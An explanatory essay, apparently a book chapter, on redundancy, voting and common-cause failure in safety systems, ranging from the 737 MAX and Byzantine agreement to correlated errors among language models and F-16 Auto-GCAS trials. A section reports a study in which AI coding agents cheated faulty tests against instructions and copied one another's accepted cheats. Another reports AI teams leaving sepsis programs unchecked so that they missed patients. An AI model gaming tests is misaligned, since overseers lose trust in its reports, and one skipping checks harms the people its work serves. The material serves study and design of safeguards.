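Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after an automatic system called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor. The crashes killed 346 people. MCAS tilts the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, is too high. According to the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), the aircraft needs MCAS to meet handling rules because its engines are larger and further forward than on earlier 737s.

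Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. The first aircraft, flown by Lion Air, had a replacement sensor that was miscalibrated during an earlier repair. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed the reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors. According to Levin's *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020), congressional investigators also blamed deception by Boeing and errors in government oversight.

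The limits on MCAS's authority were also inadequate. It could move the tail surface that controls the nose only a fixed amount at a time. But if a pilot corrected the movement with an electric switch and then released it, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Repeated activations moved the surface so far that pilots could no longer compensate with the control column alone. On the second aircraft, MCAS activated four times, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The power company's software would have the same gap if it limited each block to 60 minutes but not the number of blocks, because it could then keep staff out all week.

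Comparing the two sensors' readings would have exposed the fault. The aircraft had a warning for when the readings differed, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before it crashed, but that crew switched off the motor MCAS was using and landed safely. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew could handle the problem, though one success was weak evidence about what other crews would do. It ordered airlines to follow a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash four months later, the FAA required a design whose safety did not depend on how quickly pilots reacted.

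The revised software compares both sensors and, if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. This is in effect a 2-out-of-2 rule, which reduces false activations but increases missed ones. That trade-off is sensible here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, while a false activation can be fatal.

Two sensors alone give no middle reading to select, so Boeing's software uses its own previous result as a third value. Suppose the previous result was 5 degrees, one sensor reads 5, and a faulty one swings between 1 and 9. The middle value is 5 at both extremes, so the swings have no effect. If both sensors jump to about 9, the result follows them. Taking the middle value filters out small oscillations, while the 5.5-degree check handles large disagreements.

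A second sensor makes a false MCAS activation less likely, but MCAS still relies on one sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in the other and ignores it. The FAA considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. Even then, the new limits would make a false activation survivable. MCAS could activate only once, by at most 2.5 degrees, until the measured angle fell again, and it would stop before moving the tail surface too far for the pilots to keep control with the column alone.

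### Channels that tell different partners different things

The cases so far involve a faulty channel that gives every recipient the same wrong answer. A channel with a Byzantine fault can behave arbitrarily, for example by sending "act" to one partner and "hold" to another. This can happen without malice, as when a failing circuit sends a signal so weak that one computer reads it as 1 and another on the same wire reads it as 0.

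Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied how the working parts of a system can still agree. They imagined generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
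- If the commander is loyal, they follow the order the commander sent.

Three generals can't meet both conditions if one is a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant, a traitor, tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because the commander is loyal.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant truthfully tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, which breaks the first condition. Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because the traitor can keep up the same lie.

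With four generals, one extra round of messages solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he now has. If the commander is loyal and the third lieutenant is a traitor, the first two each have two truthful reports and at most one false one, so they obey the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three orders and reach the same decision, retreating by default if there is no majority.

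In general, surviving *f* traitors takes

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

generals. To see why fewer won't do, suppose that six generals could survive two traitors. Three generals could then each play the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the three could survive one traitor, which is impossible.

Agreement also takes time and messages. Each additional faulty computer that the system must tolerate, where a faulty computer may send conflicting messages, requires another round. Sharing one computer's value takes 9 messages among four computers that must tolerate one faulty member, and 156 among seven that must tolerate two.

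The result assumes that a traitor can lie about what someone else said. Lamport and colleagues showed that if every message carries its sender's signature and nobody can forge one, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. In the three-general case, the lieutenants would show each other contradictory orders signed by the commander, and both would know that the commander was the traitor.

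### Why a trusted voter needs fewer channels

A system with a trusted voter that sees every channel's answer needs only

*n* ≥ 2*f* + 1

channels to survive *f* faulty ones. To stop the faulty channels from triggering the action by themselves, the rule must require at least *f* + 1 votes. To stop them from blocking it, the *n* − *f* working channels must be able to supply those votes alone. Both are possible only when *n* is at least 2*f* + 1, assuming the working channels all reach the right answer.

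Tolerating one faulty channel requires three channels with a trusted voter and four without one. Tolerating two requires five with a voter and seven without. A voter reduces the number because each channel gives it a single answer, so a faulty channel can't send conflicting answers to the others. However, the whole system then depends on the voter working correctly.

Some systems have no natural place for a central voter. Suppose four AI agents each control the network links at a different site, and the company wants either every site isolated or none. If an attacker has taken over one agent, that agent could report an attack to two of the others and deny it to the third. If the honest agents are divided on whether to isolate, these conflicting reports could leave some sites isolated and others connected. A procedure that ensures the honest agents all reach the same decision would prevent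 this.

A reactor with four channels and several voting circuits needs no rounds of messages. If the three working channels all detect high pressure, every circuit gets enough votes whatever the faulty channel does. The faulty channel can affect the result only when the working ones are divided, usually because the pressure is close to the limit. Lamport and colleagues make the same point about generals and add that when the loyal ones are almost evenly split, neither decision is clearly bad.

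### Applying Byzantine agreement to AI

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose treating AI models like the generals. Several models would assess the same situation, and the system would act only when enough of them agreed. They recommend 3*f* + 1 models with different designs, training data and suppliers, so that a fault in one is less likely to appear in the rest. The paper is a design proposal, without experiments.

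Voting is attractive because nobody has to prove that any particular model is safe. If an attacker corrupts one of four models, the other three can overrule it. Tolerating one faulty model takes about four times the computing power of running a single model, and exchanging messages adds delay.

Many emergency systems would not need the full method. If all the models send their answers to one simple circuit that counts the votes, three models are enough to tolerate one corrupted model. The messages and the fourth model are worthwhile when no central voter can be trusted, as in the example of the four sites.

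The guarantee also requires that no more than *f* models are wrong at once. A general who misjudges the enemy but reports honestly is still loyal, but an AI model that misreads an attack casts a wrong vote even if it reports its reading accurately. Agreement can't make up for models that are often wrong. If four models each misread 1% of cases independently, two or more are wrong in about 0.06% of cases, but if each misreads 10%, that rises to 5%.

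One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car with five decision modules. Four classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The other four outvote it, so the car drives on.

Whether the majority is right depends on how often the modules miss people. Suppose 1% of such objects are people, hitting a person is 10,000 times worse than braking for a bag, and each module mistakes 1% of bags for people. The car should then brake whenever the chance of a person is above about 1 in 10,000. The chance after a four-to-one vote, if the modules err independently, is:

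| People each module misses | Chance that the object is a person | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 100 million | Drive on |
| 30% | About 1 in 170 | Brake |

The better rule changes when each module misses about 10% of people. With very accurate modules, a single vote to brake is almost certainly a mistake, and the paper's rule is correct. But if the modules often miss people, perhaps at night, four votes for "bag" are weak evidence against one for "person". A simple majority of such modules would miss 16% of people, while braking on any single vote would miss 0.2%. Braking on any single vote would also stop the car for about 5% of bags, which carries some risk from the cars behind.

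The car could slow down if one module votes to stop, which would give the modules time to check again, and make an emergency stop if two do.

deVadoss and Artzt recognise the problem in general terms. They note that a strict majority can miss a danger that only one specialised module detects, and suggest giving more weight to the sensor that works best in the conditions, such as radar in fog. But they also describe the requirement for a quorum, the minimum number of agreeing votes, as a way of avoiding false negatives. For an emergency action, the binomial formula gives the opposite result. The more votes the action requires, the more emergencies the system misses.

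A quorum could still favour safety if the car needed one to keep driving. If all five modules had to agree that the road was clear, one vote for "person" would stop the car. A Byzantine agreement method can work whether the quorum is required for driving or for stopping, so the designers have to decide which action needs it and which happens by default.

The paper also suggests flagging or replacing a module that often disagrees with the rest. Flagging is a good way to find a broken module, but replacing the module could remove the only one that detects a rare danger. Before replacing a module, engineers should check its disagreements against what actually happened.

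### Agreement and correctness

Even a perfect agreement method guarantees only that the working channels reach the same decision. In "The Byzantine Generals Problem", Lamport and colleagues wanted the generals to avoid bad plans as well as to agree, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They relied on a majority of loyal generals judging the enemy correctly. They also warned that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method ensures only that every processor uses the same values. They recommended several separate devices for important inputs.

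If Boeing had run the original MCAS on four flight computers with a flawless agreement method but connected them all to the same faulty sensor, they would have agreed that the angle of attack was too high and pushed the nose down together. deVadoss and Artzt concede that AI models with a shared bias or a flawed objective could likewise agree on a bad decision. Four models defending a power company could agree to disconnect it if an attacker had forged the log they were all reading.

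## When redundant systems make the same mistake

The voting figures so far assume that each channel's mistakes are unrelated to the others'. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several channels fail, though not necessarily at the same moment. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, quotes a nuclear-industry definition that requires only that the faults exist at the same time or close together. Four relays from a bad batch could fail one by one over a year, without anyone noticing, and leave the system useless in an emergency.

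Engineers often describe shared failures using the beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures that hit all the channels together. Suppose each channel misses 1% of emergencies and beta is 5%. Then all the channels miss 0.05% of emergencies together, whatever the voting rule. If four channels failed independently, a 2-out-of-4 rule would miss only about 0.0004%, less than a hundredth as many.

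| Rule | Missed emergencies if channels are independent | Missed emergencies if beta is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| 2-out-of-4 | 0.000004 | 0.0005 |
| 2-out-of-10 | Almost 0 | 0.0005 |

When channels can fail together, moving from a 2-out-of-3 to a 2-out-of-4 system prevents only about a third of missed emergencies, and adding six more channels prevents almost none of the rest. Halving beta, the fraction of channel failures that are shared, would halve the remaining misses.

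Shared errors also make a unanimous vote much weaker evidence. Suppose four channels each activate falsely in 1% of cases. A unanimous vote to act multiplies the odds of a real emergency by about 96 million if their errors are independent, but by only about 1,900 if 5% of the false activations are shared. When one case in 10,000 is a real emergency, those shared errors reduce the chance that a unanimous vote to act is correct from almost 100% to about 16%.

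Estimating beta is difficult because shared failures are rare. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, engineers estimate it by scoring a checklist of design and operating practices. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its figures for the petroleum industry on operating experience. The model is also a simplification because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, while a real one may disable only two out of three.

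### Twenty-seven programs for one decision

Identical programs share every bug, so an obvious remedy is to have different people write each one. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written this way fail independently. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile.

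Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. A version failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong, even if its launch decision was right.

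Individually, the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 of the million tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were subtle errors in geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The students had also named similar parts of the task as the hardest, and difficult problems lead people to the same mistakes even if they never talk to each other.

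Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen versions would have failed together on about 37 tests in a million, a roughly 19-fold improvement over the average single version. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold, so a designer who assumed independence would have overestimated the benefit of voting by a factor of more than 30.

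The experiment covered one problem, in programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared faults with others. The question has become practical again because AI models can write extra versions cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this.

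### Two frozen sensors on an Airbus A320

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people aboard. The airline was about to return the leased aircraft to its owner, and the crew was testing its systems. According to the *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving during level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed in the same position until the crash.

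Later in the flight, the crew slowed down to test the aircraft's stall protection. It failed to activate because ice had blocked two of the three sensors, as *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains. The pilots lost control.

According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, someone had rinsed the aircraft with water three days earlier without covering the sensors. Water got inside them and froze at altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the investigators also blamed human factors, including the crew's lack of training for test flights.

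Both sensors stuck in level flight, presumably at similar angles, so their readings would have stayed close together as the real angle rose. When two of three sensors are stuck at similar values, a 2-out-of-3 or median rule uses their readings and discards the third, even if the third is accurate. The disagreement check on the revised 737 MAX would also fail to detect two sensors frozen at the same angle.

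On the MAX, a faulty sensor caused false activations, while the frozen sensors on the A320 caused a missed emergency. A third sensor of the same kind protects well against one sensor breaking by itself, but poorly against water from a hose, which can get into several sensors and freeze.

### The effective number of votes

The beta factor treats each failure as either private or shared by everyone. For AI models, whose errors overlap to different degrees, it is more useful to ask how many independent votes would carry the same information. If *n* channels have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of votes is

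*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each vote has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. Correlation raises that to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, and the effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance. It equals *n* when *r* is 0 and falls to 1 when *r* is 1. It can never exceed 1/*r*, however many channels there are.

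Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine AI models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth

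9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The 95% confidence interval is 2.07 to 2.31. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the total above about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had kept the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

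Most of these models are now old, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the effective number was also between 2 and 2.5 on two other sets of sentences and on a test of choosing the better of two answers, where accuracy was higher.

For two channels that rarely fail, *r* is roughly the same as the beta factor. A correlation of 0.391 would mean that when one model misses an emergency, the other also misses it about 40% of the time, even if each misses only 1% of emergencies overall. That figure was measured on hard questions and may not carry over to easy alarms, but a designer who assumes a beta of 5% for AI models needs evidence for it.

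### Questions that every model gets wrong

A designer cannot work out from the average correlation how often all the channels fail at once. Suppose three models each miss 10 attacks in 100, and any two of them share 4 misses. The shared misses could be the same 4 attacks for all three models. A system that acts when at least one model detects an attack would then miss 4, and so would a system that requires two. Or each pair could share a different 4, with no attack missed by all three. The first system would then catch every attack, while the second would miss 12. The effective number of votes is 1.8 in both cases.

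In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) counted the questions that every model got wrong. Any voting scheme that outputs one of the models' own answers must fail on those questions, which limits its accuracy. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%), so no such vote could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A standard statistical model built from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the questions.

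The estimate rests on only seventeen questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But the direction of the error matters for safety, because a designer who measures only how pairs of models overlap may underestimate how often all the models fail together. In an emergency system, no voting rule can fix those misses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second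 model will catch a smaller share of them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 scored by the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote was weaker partly because the set included some poor models, with scores as low as 0.577. It still beat the average model by about 0.10, so voting is useful to an organisation that doesn't know in advance which model will be best.

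Some shared failures came from flaws in the test. Of the five questions that all 15 models got wrong, one depended on a document the models did not have, and another was ambiguous. Faulty questions may also account for some of the failures Chen counted. In an emergency, though, a missing document or an ambiguous reading would be a real common cause of failure.

Unlike these tests, an emergency vote whose only options are to act or to hold has just one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The useful figure is therefore how often both are wrong on the same decision, which Kohli and Chen measured, rather than how often they choose the same wrong option.

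An emergency system can also make better use of a lone correct vote. On 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model was right, but a panel has no way to identify which one. If blocking remote access does little harm, an emergency system doesn't need to identify the correct model, because it can block access whenever any model votes to do so. This causes more false activations.

### Choosing models that fail differently

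Supporters of voting can reply that models don't have to be chosen at random. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) added models one at a time, each time choosing the one that contributed the most new information. This did better than picking the most accurate models under the same limit on the number of models. But they also proved that if every pair of models is equally correlated, an error floor remains even with infinitely many models. By their formula, the floor is about 3.5% for models that are each right 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 in the hidden factor behind their errors.

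Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a way to choose models without first testing them on the task. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Answers with a similar structure compress better together than apart. After correcting for length and the characters used, they found that pairs whose answers had less structure in common were less likely to give the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests.

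Tieman and Markou used this to pick diverse sets of five models and compared them with equally capable sets. Under a majority vote, the diverse sets gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 correct answers instead of 71.6. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the number of wrong answers fell by only about a tenth. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gain is small because today's models differ so little from one another. They tested only questions with fixed answers, not agents working on a live system.

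Buying models from different families is a cruder version of the same idea. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, that happens with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one version of the test, which used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered *r* from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

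By the formula, two models that are each wrong on 10% of claims are both wrong on 4.2% of them if the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.36, and on 3.3% if *r* is 0.26. But if the second model in the less correlated pair is wrong on 15% of claims, both are wrong on 4.3%, slightly more than in the more correlated pair. A less correlated model is therefore worth choosing when it is about as accurate as the alternative.

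### Agents that copy one another

Two models can make the same mistake without communicating if they learned from similar data or read the same faulty sensor. Agents that can see each other's work can also copy each other's mistakes. Suppose three agents each misjudge 5% of alarms independently. A majority of them is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If the other two see the first agent's verdict and copy it nine times in ten, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time, about as often as a single agent.

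*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads between AI agents. The 17 experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. An agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating.

When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

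An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread to 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. Despite the warning, 82% of agents cheated when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it did not.

Some agents cheated without copying. In one experiment, agents worked alone with nothing to copy, but were told in their instructions that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of these 68 agents, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that had an empty record and were not told this. A shared instruction can thus be a common cause of cheating even when agents never communicate.

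Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat, so copying depends on the model. Cheating on a test is different from misjudging an emergency. The closest parallel is probably a shared incident log where one agent closes an alarm without investigating it, the system marks it as resolved, and other agents learn to do the same.

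### Agents that leave the problem to someone else

A team can also fail because each agent does its own part and none of them checks the whole. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

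In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both requirements was impossible. Programs built by teams generally caught fewer cases than those built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for two other recent models, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable ones.

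The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap across models fell from 24 points to 4. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller and the same behaviours explained less of them.

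Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down safety requirements for the whole system and name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the system. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points compared with the ordinary team.

The safety score on that task measures only missed emergencies. A program that treated every patient, at $4,000 each, would score perfectly, so part of what the researchers call safer behaviour is accepting more unnecessary treatment in order to miss fewer emergencies. The scores also come only from Anthropic models. The finding about who checks the finished system applies more widely, because an agent that never runs the complete program can't correct either kind of error.

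### Designing against shared mistakes

Giving redundant systems different evidence is usually the most effective way to reduce shared mistakes. Suppose a panel of AI models misses 5% of attacks because all of them read the same logs. Adding a simple network sensor that misses 20% of attacks, for unrelated reasons, would cut the misses to 1% if either the panel or the sensor could trigger the action. Another model reading the same logs might catch none of the attacks the panel missed. The sensor's false activations would add to the panel's, so this approach best suits actions that are reversible and do little harm if triggered by mistake.

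Staff should also service and update one channel at a time, and test it before they start on the next, so that a careless wash or a bad software update is less likely to disable them all. AI models that share a prompt, a software library or a cloud provider can fail together even if they come from different companies.

To prevent copying, each agent should record its vote before it can see the others'. When agents must share work, Vaid recommends marking it as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents raise warnings before then. Reversing an acceptance also helped, though 68% of agents still copied a cheat after seeing a note that an audit had overturned its acceptance. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting the cheat from the record would work better.

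Someone also has to be responsible for the overall result of the vote. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead could rewrite anything, which is useful while a team is building a system. During an emergency, the same power would let one faulty agent overrule every channel. It would be safer for the lead to test the complete system beforehand and report problems, without being able to change the votes.

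Operators can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. Operators could also ask every model whether a log shows an attack and, separately, whether it shows normal activity. This catches only models that contradict themselves, so it would miss an attack that all of them consistently mistake for normal activity.

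The studies of correlated AI errors are only indirect evidence about emergencies. Researchers choose test questions hard enough to separate good models from bad ones. An alarm may be much easier to judge, which would make errors rarer. But shared errors could also be more common than the tests suggest, because a real emergency may be unlike anything in the models' training data, and an attacker can search for an input that fools all of them.

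An organisation therefore needs to test its own channels on simulated emergencies and record which emergencies each channel misses, as well as how many. If four channels each miss 5 of 100 simulated attacks, they may have missed 20 different attacks or the same 5. A 2-out-of-4 rule, which responds when at least two channels detect an attack, would catch every attack in the first case and miss 5 in the second.

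## Trial periods and how operators come to trust a system

Tests on simulated emergencies can show how often a system is wrong, but not how much people will rely on it once they work with it. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes it as accepting vulnerability to another person or to a technology. A system is trustworthy if relying on it is warranted. Trust and trustworthiness can each change without the other, so a trial period should measure both.

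Over-trust leads to misuse, as when a pilot counts on an automatic recovery to escape from dives it was never designed for, and under-trust leads to disuse, such as switching off a system that would have prevented a crash. Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, asked engineers to mark their position on a graph of trust against a system's capability. Points on the diagonal show trust that matches capability, points above it show over-trust, and points below it show under-trust.

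People can also trust a system in one respect and not in another. When the engineers predicted where pilots would put themselves on the graph, one engineer marked two points, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and one for trust that it would not interfere with the mission. The first concerns missed emergencies and the second concerns false activations, and a single rating of trust combines them.

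### The stages of a trial

An organisation can extend a system's authority in steps. The first is a silent trial, in which the system runs on live data in its real setting while its outputs change nothing. No standard sets out the whole sequence for emergency systems, but it could look like this:

| Stage | What to measure | What earns promotion | What should cause demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Missed emergencies and false activations, checked against what really happened | Both error rates stay within limits set in advance, including on simulated emergencies | A broken data feed or a fall in accuracy sends the system back to its developers |
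| Advice only | Whether staff decide better with the advice than without it | Total harm falls when staff have the advice | Staff follow bad advice or ignore good advice so often that it no longer helps |
| Action after approval | False alarms approved, real alarms answered too late, side effects of the action | Delay does more harm than the reviewer prevents, and acting is the better default when nobody answers | The action does more damage than expected |
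| Action with a veto window | False activations stopped, real responses blocked or delayed | The window costs more than it saves | False activations rise, or acting is no longer the better default |
| Action with later review | Both kinds of error, time taken to reverse mistakes, changes in how staff work | The organisation renews the mandate | Harm exceeds the agreed limit, or the system or its surroundings change |

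Operators can use the trial to estimate the quantities in the earlier cost rule one at a time. If a power company's software raises 50 alarms during its silent trial and 10 are real attacks, the chance that an alarm is real, *p*, is about 20%. The approval stage then shows how often reviewers approve false alarms and how often they respond to real ones too late. An operator may therefore move software to the next stage if its reviewers are slow, but not if the same software has quick reviewers.

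The consequences of a false activation are the last thing operators learn about, because the software has no effect on the network until it acts. A drill can show some of them earlier.

Live data alone may contain too few emergencies to show how many the system misses. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* addresses a similar problem in medicine. Before an AI system leaves its silent trial, the guide requires developers to test it on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants or showing anatomy unlike anything in the training data, and to report results separately for different groups of patients. The power company's equivalent might be to test its system on forged logs and report results separately for each site.

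The trial also delays the protection the system could provide. A real attack during the silent trial gets no more response than it would have had before, and at the approval stage some responses will come too late. Some systems can't go through every stage. For instance, a pilot who has lost consciousness can't take advice or approve a recovery.

### A system that takes control from the pilot

Work on the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, began in 1984, according to Niedober and colleagues, and the system entered service in 2014. It tracks the aircraft's position over a digital map of the terrain and compares its projected path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and hands control back to the pilot.

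Earlier systems only warned pilots. A review for the Pentagon in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate at which pilots flew working aircraft into the ground had not changed, despite many warning systems. Disoriented or unconscious pilots could not respond to a warning, and other pilots switched the equipment off because it frequently gave unnecessary warnings.

The designers of Auto-GCAS therefore worked from three principles, ranked in order of priority. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, sets them out:

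1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not impede.** Pilots must still be able to fly low, fight, use weapons against ground targets and keep close formation.
3. **Avoid collision.** The system must manoeuvre the aircraft away from the ground.

Ranking crash prevention last makes sense for Auto-GCAS because pilots can turn the system off if it annoys them, and it can't prevent crashes while it is off. Suppose one design prevents 98% of crashes when it is running, but pilots switch it off on 30% of flights, so it prevents about 69% overall. A less sensitive design that prevents 90% and that nobody switches off would save more lives. False activations can therefore cause missed emergencies later, and a silent trial would not reveal this effect.

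### Finding the last acceptable moment

Pilots consider a recovery that starts too early a false activation, even if the aircraft is heading for the ground, because they may be about to pull up themselves. The engineers needed to know how late a recovery had to start before pilots stopped seeing it as premature.

Researchers had pilots fly towards terrain in varied conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Each pilot then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Previous work had looked for a minimum height above the ground, but the new tests measured time, which gave a much simpler answer. A recovery was acceptable if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. Niedober and colleagues report that this limit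 was the same for all aircraft, because the calculation of the last moment already accounts for how well each type can manoeuvre.

Engineers call the 1.5 seconds a nuisance budget. It has to cover all the system's uncertainties, including errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted recovery path. Pilots would accept the system if these errors meant it had to start 1 second early to be safe. If it had to start 2 seconds early, it would either annoy pilots or be unsafe, and the engineers would need better maps or sensors.

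The same time limit rules out a warning. An alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery, so any warning that leaves enough time to respond comes too early to be acceptable. For this emergency, delegating the action reduced both kinds of error at once, because the machine could wait for evidence that would come too late for a human to act on.

By the end of testing in autumn 2010, the Air Force Research Laboratory had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. That is good evidence against frequent failures under the conditions tested, though weaker evidence against rare ones.

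### How pilots came to trust it

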